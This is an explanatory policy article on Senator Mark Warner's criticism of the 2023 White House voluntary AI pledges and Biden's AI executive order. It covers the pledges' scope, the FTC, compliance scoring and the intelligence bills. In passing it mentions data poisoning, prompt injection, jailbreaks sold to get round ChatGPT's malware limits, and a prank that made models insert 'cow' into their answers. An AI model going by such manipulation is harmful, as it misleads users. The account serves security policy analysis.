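# Mark Warner's responses to the 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments and executive order

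## Background: Warner, the company pledges and the three ways a government can act

In 2023 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US spy agencies. On 21 July the Biden White House announced voluntary safety, security and trust pledges by seven artificial intelligence (AI) companies (the July commitments), and on 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (the order). Warner welcomed both but thought neither was enough, and he wanted Congress to legislate. In his office's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023) he called the July commitments "a step in the right direction" but wanted "some degree of regulation" as well. Three days later he wrote to Biden, in a letter released with his office's *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023),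 that responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress". In his office's *Senate Intel Chairman Warner on President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) he called the order "a good step forward" but said the country still needed "additional legislative measures".

According to his office, Senator Mark Warner spent 20 years in technology and business, invested early in mobile phones, co-founded the company that became Nextel and put money into hundreds of start-ups. He then served as governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in 2008. Around 2010 he joined the Intelligence Committee, which probably explains better than his business career why security became his main concern about AI. The committee had run a bipartisan investigation into Russia's use of social media to interfere in the 2016 election, according to Axios in *Senate Intel gets in on the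 AI conversation* (2023). Warner saw AI as a new tool for the same kind of operation. In September 2023, when an interviewer asked about Chinese image generators built to imitate American voters, he called the danger to the coming election "an enormous risk", according to CBS News' transcript *Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia on "Face the Nation"* (2023).

Warner also had a tactical reason for starting with security. In the spring of 2023, he told Jordan Schneider in *Sen. Warner on the RESTRICT Act, AI, Bipartisanship on China* that it was "a safe, good spot to put a marker down", because he expected broad agreement on it. He argued that engineers had added security to most earlier computer systems after the fact, but that AI developers still had time to build it in. He gave the example of a computer scientist who had got AI systems to include the word "cow" in their answers about him. The prank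 was harmless, but it showed that an outsider could change a model's answers to its users. Warner's argument drew on a grievance about social media, where Congress had let the companies go ahead and then, in his view, done a "pitiful" job of setting limits.

### Pledge, order and statute

In 2023, Warner objected mostly to the kind of policy instrument the White House had used, and much less to its aims. Three kinds of instrument are relevant here.

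| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Only the companies that make it | No penalty of its own; perhaps a deception case | The company |
| Executive order | Federal officials and agencies; companies mostly at one remove | Depends on the legal power behind the order | The president, any later president, a court, and in many cases Congress |
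| Statute (a law passed by Congress) | Anyone Congress names in it, companies included | Whatever penalties Congress wrote into it | Congress, by passing another law, or a court that strikes it down |

The attraction of a pledge is speed, but a company can drop it when it no longer wants to keep it. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, welcomed the July commitments in ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance* (2023), arguing that companies and officials can draw up and revise such promises much faster than Congress can write laws.

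An executive order is a written directive from the president. It can have the force of law only if the president already holds the power he is using. Kevin Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction written for Congress, traces that power either to Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or to a statute in which Congress has delegated some of its power. A president therefore usually needs an existing statute to require a private company to do something. Most orders instead tell officials what to do and affect private people "only indirectly", in the words of a 1957 House report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. An order also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

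Orders are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule about labour unions. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed him in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it with dozens of other Biden measures revoked that day.

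Congress can also cancel an executive order, but only if the president was using power that Congress had delegated to him. It cannot directly revoke an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone, as the National Constitution Center explains in *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. Congress can instead write an order's text into a statute, which a new president cannot undo with a signature. A statute is the slowest of the three to make because both chambers have to pass it and the president normally has to sign it, and repealing it takes the same steps.

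### The July commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), runs to a few pages and contains eight pledges. In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Test models before major releases by having their own staff and outside experts attack them in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"). The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
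2. Share information with governments and with each other about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and against their own employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other markers of origin, so that people can tell when AI has made a picture, a video or a recording.
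6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its abilities, its limits, the uses it suits and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems, for instance climate change and the early detection of cancer.

A scope clause above the list limits any pledge that mentions particular models to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House defined the frontier as any model already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, and for images OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The pledges on testing, protection of weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarking and public reports are worded so that this clause applies to them. So on the day of the announcement, those five pledges covered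 no product that anyone could use. They would apply only to the next generation, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A company could also release a new model weaker than GPT-4 without the five pledges applying to it, a gap that Warner complained about within days.

The clause changed when more companies joined. On 12 September the White House announced pledges from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). For this group the threshold was each company's own best model, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The new wording therefore covered the next flagship model from a company some way behind the leaders,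 whereas the July wording would have exempted that company's models until one of them beat everything on the market.

Several of the promises were looser than the summary suggests. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out that the watermarking pledge leaves out text, an obvious tool for disinformation campaigns, and that nothing in the pledges ties red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. On a literal reading, a company could find something alarming in testing, disclose it and release the model anyway without breaking its pledge.

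The commitments included no fines or other penalties, no inspector and no procedure for complaints. Matt O'Brien and Zeke Miller of the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The privacy group EPIC made the same criticism in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

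A fairly serious qualification is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a broken public promise can count as deception. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the agency could use this power on the July commitments and probably would. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary US-EU privacy programmes. The firm thought the promises to test models and to report their limits were definite enough to enforce at once, but conceded that verbs like "prioritizing" left the companies room. Because a deception case needs a false statement, the FTC could not act on this ground against a company that had promised nothing, or over a model outside the scope clause.

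Warner and the White House agreed in principle that binding rules should follow the pledges. The White House described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said they would last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

### The April 2023 letters

Warner had reached his view before there were any pledges to judge. On 26 April 2023 he wrote to the chief executives of ten companies: OpenAI, Scale AI, Meta, Google, Apple, Stability AI, Midjourney, Anthropic, Percipient.ai and Microsoft. His office's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023) reproduces the letter. Most of it is about security, and it names three risks that ordinary software does not have in the same form:

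- **Data supply chain.** A model learns from data that other people produced, so faults in the origin, quality or accuracy of the data become faults in the model.
- **Data poisoning.** An attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something false or harmful.
- **Adversarial examples.** An attacker leaves the training alone and feeds the finished model an input designed to make it go wrong.

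Warner argued that all of these risks get worse when companies build models into larger systems without working out how the parts depend on each other. He was also worried about misuse, as people had already found "often foreseeable" prompts that got public chatbots to break their rules and help with malware, phishing and disinformation. The footnotes in the copies posted by Senator Mark Warner's office (2023) cite technical papers for the first group of risks and mostly press reports for misuse, including an Ars Technica story about hackers who sold a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on malware.

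Warner asked the companies sixteen questions, with answers due by 26 May. He asked what limits each company placed on outsiders' access to its model and how it monitored for prohibited uses. He asked whether third parties tested its systems and whether it gave customers full documentation of the training data. He also asked how it defended against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and how it would warn businesses that had built on its model about a security breach. Last, he asked the companies to name any security problems specific to AI that policymakers should address.

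The July pledges on outside testing, protection of weights and public reports all correspond to questions Warner had asked. None of the eight pledges deals with where training data comes from or whether someone has tampered with it, although Warner had put those two risks first. Kelley Drye noted the same omission from a legal perspective. The pledges also contain nothing specific on prompt injection or on warning business customers after a breach.

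The companies that received Warner's April letter only partly overlapped with those that made the White House commitments. Of the ten that received the letter, five made the commitments in July (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple and Midjourney had still not joined in mid-August, when Warner wrote to them again, according to his office's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023). Neither White House announcement lists Percipient.ai.

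At the end of the first paragraph of his April letter, Warner wrote that, beyond anything the industry might commit to, it was clear that "some level of regulation is necessary in this field". This was 86 days before the White House announced the July commitments, and about a week before the May meeting at which Biden's officials pressed four AI companies on safety. In July, Warner said that commitments alone would not do, "as I have said before", and the April letter confirms that he had. Reuters reported alongside the letters that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had also begun circulating a framework for AI rules in April.

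In April, though, Warner had no bill to offer. He told Schneider that guardrails were necessary and that he wanted to be "better informed before I lay out some of those principles".

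## Why Warner thought the voluntary commitments were not enough

Warner made his case three times in four weeks. He issued a one-paragraph statement on 21 July 2023, the day of the White House announcement, and wrote to President Biden on 24 July. On 16 August he sent letters to the heads of thirteen AI companies (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023). All three responses are friendly in tone. In the letter to Biden, which his office released, he wrote that the July commitments "can materially reduce a range of security and safety risks" and might shape what developers regard as normal practice for their most advanced models.

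In August, Warner told the signatories that their pledges "memorialize many of the commitments sought in my April letter". This slightly overstated the overlap, since the pledges left out training data and the downstream effects of a compromised model, both of which he had raised in April.

Not all of Warner's five objections were arguments for legislation. A better pledge could have met some of them, and one was mainly a complaint about the government.

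### Earlier promises about security

In his office's July statement, Warner said that AI vendors often talk about security and safety, but that "we have repeatedly seen the expedited release of products that are exploitable". He added that businesses were already building these systems into consumer finance and critical infrastructure. His April letter had given examples of exploitable products, and in August his office gave another, citing a report that chatbots were giving out instructions on how to make an eating disorder worse.

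The argument is that another assurance from a company deserves little trust if its earlier ones have not stopped it from shipping weak products. But the July commitments were more specific than the earlier assurances, and the companies made them publicly at the White House, so breaking them would have worse consequences for the companies. Successfully tricking a chatbot also does not prove that its developer hurried. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build a chatbot that resists every hostile prompt, and a statute would not have changed that.

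A statute could have changed how much testing a company does before release, and later reporting gives Warner some support on this point. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. This is one insider's account of one release, but OpenAI had promised to test its new models, and the pledge set no minimum time or standard for the tests.

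### Less capable and open-source models

Warner's most specific complaint was about the scope clause, which limited five of the eight pledges to models more powerful than any then on the market. He asked Biden to get the companies to extend all the commitments to less capable models. He argued that these models can produce "the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise", partly because they are more widely used.

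Warner gave no figures. His claim is plausible, since fraudsters will use whatever is cheap and available, and a model with more users will probably have more abusers. But expected harm depends on severity as well as frequency, and the argument for a frontier threshold is based on severity. Suppose people use a weak model for a thousand frauds costing $10,000 each, a loss of $10 million. Suppose also that a much stronger model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone carry out an attack that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is again $10 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probability for the stronger model, so people who guess it differently can reach opposite conclusions about where to put the effort.

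Two further arguments support the threshold. A new frontier model is the most likely to surprise its developer, whereas the public has already found many of the faults in a model that has been out for months. Thorough testing is also expensive, and a small company with a weak model may not be able to afford it. However, some serious harms, such as fake sexual images of real people, do not require a frontier model.

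The most sensible arrangement is probably cheap duties for every model and expensive testing for only the strongest. Warner's request was cruder, since extending "all" of the commitments would have meant testing even fairly weak models for help with biological weapons. The September version of the pledges published by the White House handled this better, asking companies to consider each kind of risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It still didn't cover a company's smaller and cheaper models. There is no evidence that Warner's letter prompted the new wording.

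Warner also complained that the companies did not seem inclined to apply the commitments to models they had released as open source. The July text makes no exception for such models and would have covered a downloadable model more powerful than GPT-4. The open models of mid-2023 were weaker than GPT-4, so in practice the text did not cover them. The pledge to guard model weights would not have covered them either, because it applies only to unreleased weights.

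In August Warner sent the open-source complaint to all seven signatories, changing only the company's name. It fits Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model for download three days before the White House announcement, much better than it fits Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept their leading models on their own servers.

### Misuse by customers

Warner described the July commitments as "developer- and researcher-facing". He wanted the companies to add "lightweight" consumer-facing commitments covering development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release, to prevent the worst abuses of their products.

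| Abuse on Warner's list | What the July commitments contain |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people made without their consent | Watermarks or other marks of origin on AI pictures; a general promise to protect children |
| Social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly) | Nothing specific; research on discrimination and privacy |
| Real-time facial recognition | Nothing specific; research on privacy |
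| Malicious hacking | Testing before release; sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards |
| Production of biological or chemical agents | Testing before release; sharing information about dangerous capabilities |

Warner was therefore right about the first three and partly right about the others. The companies promised to find out whether a new model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, but not to stop customers from using it that way or to watch for customers who tried. A watermark shows viewers that an intimate image is fake, but it does little to help the person depicted.

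Warner's list has two weaknesses. The July commitments covered generative models, which produce text, pictures or sound, while facial recognition and social scoring mostly use other kinds of AI. By asking for limits on those uses, Warner was asking for a different agreement. His remedies also work least well on the open-source models he was worried about. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer cannot monitor what they do with it, and licence terms will not deter someone who already intends to break the law.

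Warner's concern about intimate images, which his August letters extended to child sexual abuse material, soon proved justified. Less than a year later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described image-based sexual abuse as "one of the fastest growing harmful uses of AI to-date" and called on technology companies to curb it. The administration later obtained separate voluntary commitments on the subject, adopting something like Warner's proposal, though again without a law.

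### The companies that had not joined

When Warner's office announced the August letters, it said the July commitments were "not fully comprehensive in scope or in participation". Seven of the thirteen letters went to the signatories. In these, Warner thanked each company for joining and asked it to extend the commitments to its less capable models and to adopt the consumer-facing commitments, but he included no questions or deadline.

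The other six went to Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Warner told each of them that he had been "hoping to see your company included", and put five questions to it:

1. Was the company talking to the administration about joining?
2. Was it already doing some or all of what the commitments described?
3. If not, was it willing to make them?
4. Would it go further and make commitments against the abuses on Warner's list?
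5. What other commitments did it think essential?

These letters had no deadline either, unlike the ones he sent in April. No replies to them appear to be public.

Three of the six companies that Warner wrote to in August did join the commitments. Scale AI and Stability AI were among the eight companies that the White House announced on 12 September, less than four weeks after his letters, and Apple followed in July 2024. The evidence is against crediting Warner with this. NPR (2023) reported that a White House official had already said in July that the administration expected other companies to see their obligations and would welcome them. Six of the eight companies in the September group had not received an August letter. Stability AI told a congressional subcommittee that it would take part in a public evaluation of large models, which the White House had announced on 4 May. Apple waited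 eleven months and joined after launching its own AI product.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 signatories, which do not include Databricks, Midjourney or Mistral AI. Mistral did sign a different set of voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Limited participation is the most direct argument for a statute, because only a law can bind a company that declines to volunteer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed with Warner that pledges had to include more than a few well-known firms. In Nextgov's *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*, he said they also had to go beyond security to cover civil rights and access to vital services, which Warner's letters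 hardly mention. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR that large established firms can shape such agreements to suit themselves while newcomers have no say. If he is right, pressing smaller companies to accept terms that their biggest competitors negotiated could make the market less fair, even if it made the products safer.

### Where to report an attack

In his last objection, Warner told Biden that leading vendors had "confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity". He gave three examples: a suspected break-in to a company's own network, foreign actors using its tools to write or improve malware, and foreign actors using them to mislead or intimidate voters. He did not name the vendors or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

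Warner said that the right agencies already existed, including the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US networks. But he thought they had not been "fully activated" to deal with AI companies, their customers and independent researchers. The July commitments include a promise to work towards sharing information with governments, but they do not name an office to receive it. This is the government's failing, and a president could do much to fix it without a new law. Warner asked Biden to start on the strategy that his committee had written into that year's intelligence bill.

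The problem seems to have continued into 2024. That May, Warner questioned the companies that had signed the Munich Tech Accord, a separate voluntary agreement on deceptive AI in elections. This time he published the answers (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down*, 2024). Twenty companies replied, and four, including Inflection, did not. Warner was "deeply concerned" that companies still had no robust, standard way to share information with each other, and disappointed that few gave users a clear channel for reporting impersonation. Many had clear policies against misuse, he wrote, but said little about how they enforced them or what they spent on enforcement.

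### Pledges as a faster alternative to law

The counterargument is that voluntary pledges are faster than legislation. Castro and Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation wanted the administration to keep adjusting the pledges as the technology changed, and to discourage Europe from "heavy-handed regulations" that would hurt American businesses. They were clearly right about speed. The White House called in the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, had seven signatures by late July and issued a reworded text in September. More than three years later, Congress had yet to agree on meaningful safeguards, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026).

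Pledges have other advantages too. Several people told Transformer that the commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action, and Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different ways of meeting them. Warner did not really dispute any of this, and he asked for more pledges himself "in the interim" while Congress worked on legislation. He disagreed with Castro and Omaar about what should come afterwards.

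A pledge is quick largely because it contains only what the companies will agree to, which is a problem for the argument from speed. Pledges are also easy to revise, so companies can weaken them as well as strengthen them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several systems of AI governance, the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. But they also write their own commitments, choose the tests and change the terms unilaterally, and when one of them weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Wang and colleagues found little evidence either way on whether binding rules do better, because most AI rules, binding or voluntary, were still too new.

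### Whether the companies kept their promises

The best evidence on compliance also comes from Wang and colleagues, who broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed about 76% of the time, which is only moderately reassuring because two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

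The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven July signatories averaged 69% and the eight from September 45%. Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 40% or less, so joining did not by itself bring a company near the standard of the leaders. The averages for the individual pledges varied even more:

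| Pledge | Average | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made pictures and sound | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 companies described their models' abilities |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing with government |
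| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI tested for every listed risk |
| Help with society's large problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper lists Palantir's score as zero in one place and full marks in another. Model weights were the weakest area under either figure, and Warner cared most about security.

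A company could score low without breaking its commitments. Only the pledge on public reports required companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, but some of those models may not have been powerful enough for the pledges to apply under the July wording. A low score for one of those models would reflect the gap in scope that Warner complained about rather than a breach.

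A high score does not prove much either, because the researchers gave credit for visible steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

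Public documents also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored well because their usual practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the White House mostly wrote down what the most careful companies were already doing, and the pledges had the least effect where Warner was most concerned to see change.

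The companies have not formally withdrawn from the commitments, even though President Trump revoked Biden's order. In early 2025 Anthropic removed its 2023 commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Many companies have since written longer safety policies, which have much the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these policies against 65 criteria and found the wording so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept to its policy.

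## Why Warner thought the executive order was not enough

The order went further than the July commitments because it let the government demand information from companies that had made no commitments. But only a small part of the order did this, and most of it directed federal agencies to write plans, guidance and reports. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government.

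### What the order required of companies

The order's main duty on companies is in section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

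Companies had to tell the government about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though in practice it would take longer because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

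The legal power to require these reports came from the Defense Production Act. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden associated the act with wartime mobilisation and the development of Covid vaccines. Under a second statute, on economic emergencies, he told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

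Compulsory reporting improved on the pledges, especially for the security of model weights, where Wang and colleagues later scored the companies lowest. But the order set no minimum standard for security or testing, and it gave no official the power to delay a release. At the signing, Biden overstated the order's requirements when he said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. Under the order, a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway, just as it could under the July commitments.

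The order also did little about Warner's complaints from July. Its computing threshold left out less capable models. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-source models and report to the president within 270 days. The department also had to report on ways to stop AI systems from producing sexual images of real people, and then write guidance.

### Broad but shallow

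Warner's office published a one-paragraph response on the day of the signing. Warner was "impressed by the breadth" of the order and singled out its sections on the AI workforce, federal procurement and global engagement. He was also pleased that several sections were close to his own work on AI security and the government's use of AI.

The praise for the order's breadth was fair. Its workforce measures ranged from visas for foreign researchers to faster hiring of AI specialists by federal agencies. The White House budget office had to advise agencies on testing the AI they bought and getting independent checks of vendors' claims. This guidance could influence companies without regulating them, since a company that wants government contracts has a reason to meet the government's terms. The State Department was to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies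 had made.

Warner said that many of the order's sections "just scratch the surface", particularly those on health care and competition. He did not say what he wanted instead, so readers can only check his complaint against the text of the order.

The executive order covers health care at length. The Department of Health and Human Services had 90 days to set up a task force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan, so the plan could arrive as late as 27 January 2025. The department also had to produce one strategy for checking the quality of medical AI and another for regulating AI in drug development. Working with patient safety organisations that took part voluntarily, it had to create a safety programme with a common way of identifying clinical errors caused by AI and specifications for a central register of them.

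None of this immediately required hospitals or software companies to act, so Warner had a point. But a department that did not yet know how often medical AI caused errors could reasonably start by counting them. Biden had also left room for stricter measures later, since the task force could propose regulation and the drug strategy had to identify where the department might need new powers from Congress.

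Warner had a stronger case on competition. The order directed agencies to use their existing powers to promote it, including against dominant firms that controlled key inputs such as chips and computing power. But its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, and Biden only "encouraged" the commission to consider whether to use its powers. The more concrete measures were small, such as directing the Small Business Administration to give priority to AI training and support when awarding up to $2 million in prize money. Only Congress could give the commission new powers, so a longer order would not have solved this problem.

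### Overlap with the intelligence bills

Warner also criticized parts of the order for overlapping with "pending bipartisan legislation". His example was the provision on national security uses of AI, which he said duplicated some of the work in the past two Intelligence Authorization Acts. He seems to have meant the Acts for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, only the first of which was law when he spoke.

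| Provision | What it does | On 30 October 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Act, section 6702 | Tells the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on buying, developing and using AI; each intelligence agency names a senior official to lead on it | Law since December 2022 | Remained law |
| 2024 bill, section 514 | Adds detail on testing and auditing models, and on documenting bought models and synthetic training data | Passed by the Senate, not yet law | Became law in December 2023 as section 7513 of the annual defence act |
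| 2024 bill, section 515 | Tells the president to create a strategy for reporting AI threats to the government | In the committee's bill, not law | Probably dropped |

The texts of the first two are in ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702* and *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7513*, and the legal database Counsel Stack gives the dates they became law. Warner's committee approved the 2024 bill unanimously in June 2023, and the Senate passed it on 27 July as part of the defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner & Vice Chairman Rubio Praise Senate Passage of Intel Authorization Act* (2023). Before section 514 became law, Congress made it slightly stricter by requiring the director to set "minimum" guidelines for evaluating models and to review the policies every year instead of "periodically".

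Section 4.8, the part of the order Warner had in mind, told two White House officials to oversee the drafting of a national security memorandum within 270 days, but set no rules for intelligence agencies itself. The memorandum was to guide the military and the intelligence agencies on adopting AI and managing its risks, which overlaps with sections 6702 and 514. But it was also to cover the Defense and State Departments, the rights of people affected by national security uses of AI, and the use of AI by foreign adversaries. The order also told the drafters to take existing efforts into account. Warner was right that there was some duplication, but it did little harm because an agency could follow both the statute and the memorandum. His complaint was perhaps partly a reminder that Congress had acted first.

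He could have made a better complaint about section 515. This was the reporting strategy he had asked Biden to start on in July, and nothing in the order did the same job. ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2024, Title V ("Emerging Technology Competition"), Subtitle B* (2023) has the full text. AI vendors, business users and independent researchers were to have a way of warning the government about:

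1. the use of AI to write or improve malware
2. break-ins to AI systems or tampering with their supply chain, including training data
3. the use of AI to design or obtain dangerous biological agents or toxic molecules
4. foreign influence campaigns that appeared to use AI
5. any other crime committed with AI or against an AI system

The order provided for reports of clinical errors and stolen intellectual property, but not for a general reporting channel of this kind. Congress does not seem to have created one either. *Warner, Rubio Praise Passage of Intel Authorization Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023) summarizes the final Act and mentions its AI policies for intelligence agencies, but no reporting strategy. The committee then proposed nearly the same scheme again in *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (ETO AGORA, 2024). The new version let agencies brief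 vendors on foreign threats to their systems. It also required the president to tell Congress which agencies were responsible for dealing with industry, which directly addressed the complaint vendors had made to Warner.

The comparison is also awkward for Warner because all three provisions put duties on officials and none required an AI company to do anything. By that measure, the order he found insufficient did more to bind AI companies than the legislation he compared it with.

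### Schumer and the critics

Warner ended by asking for "additional legislative measures" to prioritise security and combat bias and harmful misuse, but he did not name a bill. The White House agreed in principle that legislation was needed, as it had in July. Biden said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act", though the laws he then requested were mostly about personal data and advertising to children.

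Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was warmer about the order than Warner and clearer about its limits. In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, he called it "a massive step forward". But he said that all executive orders are limited in what they can do, and that Congress now had to "augment, expand, and cement" this one. Schumer's argument applied to any executive order, however well written, whereas Warner objected to the contents of this one, and a better-written order could have answered some of his criticisms.

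Other critics thought Biden had already gone too far. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. It argued that many existing rules applied to AI, and that officials could now shut down investments on a whim. The order did not give them that power. NetChoice's warning about new companies is also hard to reconcile with a threshold so high that few start-ups could afford to reach it. The industry itself was divided. Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023).

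Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the argument more carefully, telling The Washington Times (2023) that the administration seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". The order gives his claim some support. It required officials to build the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and then take steps to make all or part of those guidelines compulsory.

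Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, compared the order to Europe's "abysmal tech policy strategy" in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), though it liked the measures to attract skilled foreign workers. Two weeks later, its *News round-up* added that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act "in an unprecedented way". That objection is serious because Congress had never voted on whether AI developers should have to report their test results. The obvious remedy is for Congress to vote on this, which is close to what Warner wanted, although the group would presumably have opposed the resulting law.

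### The national security memorandum

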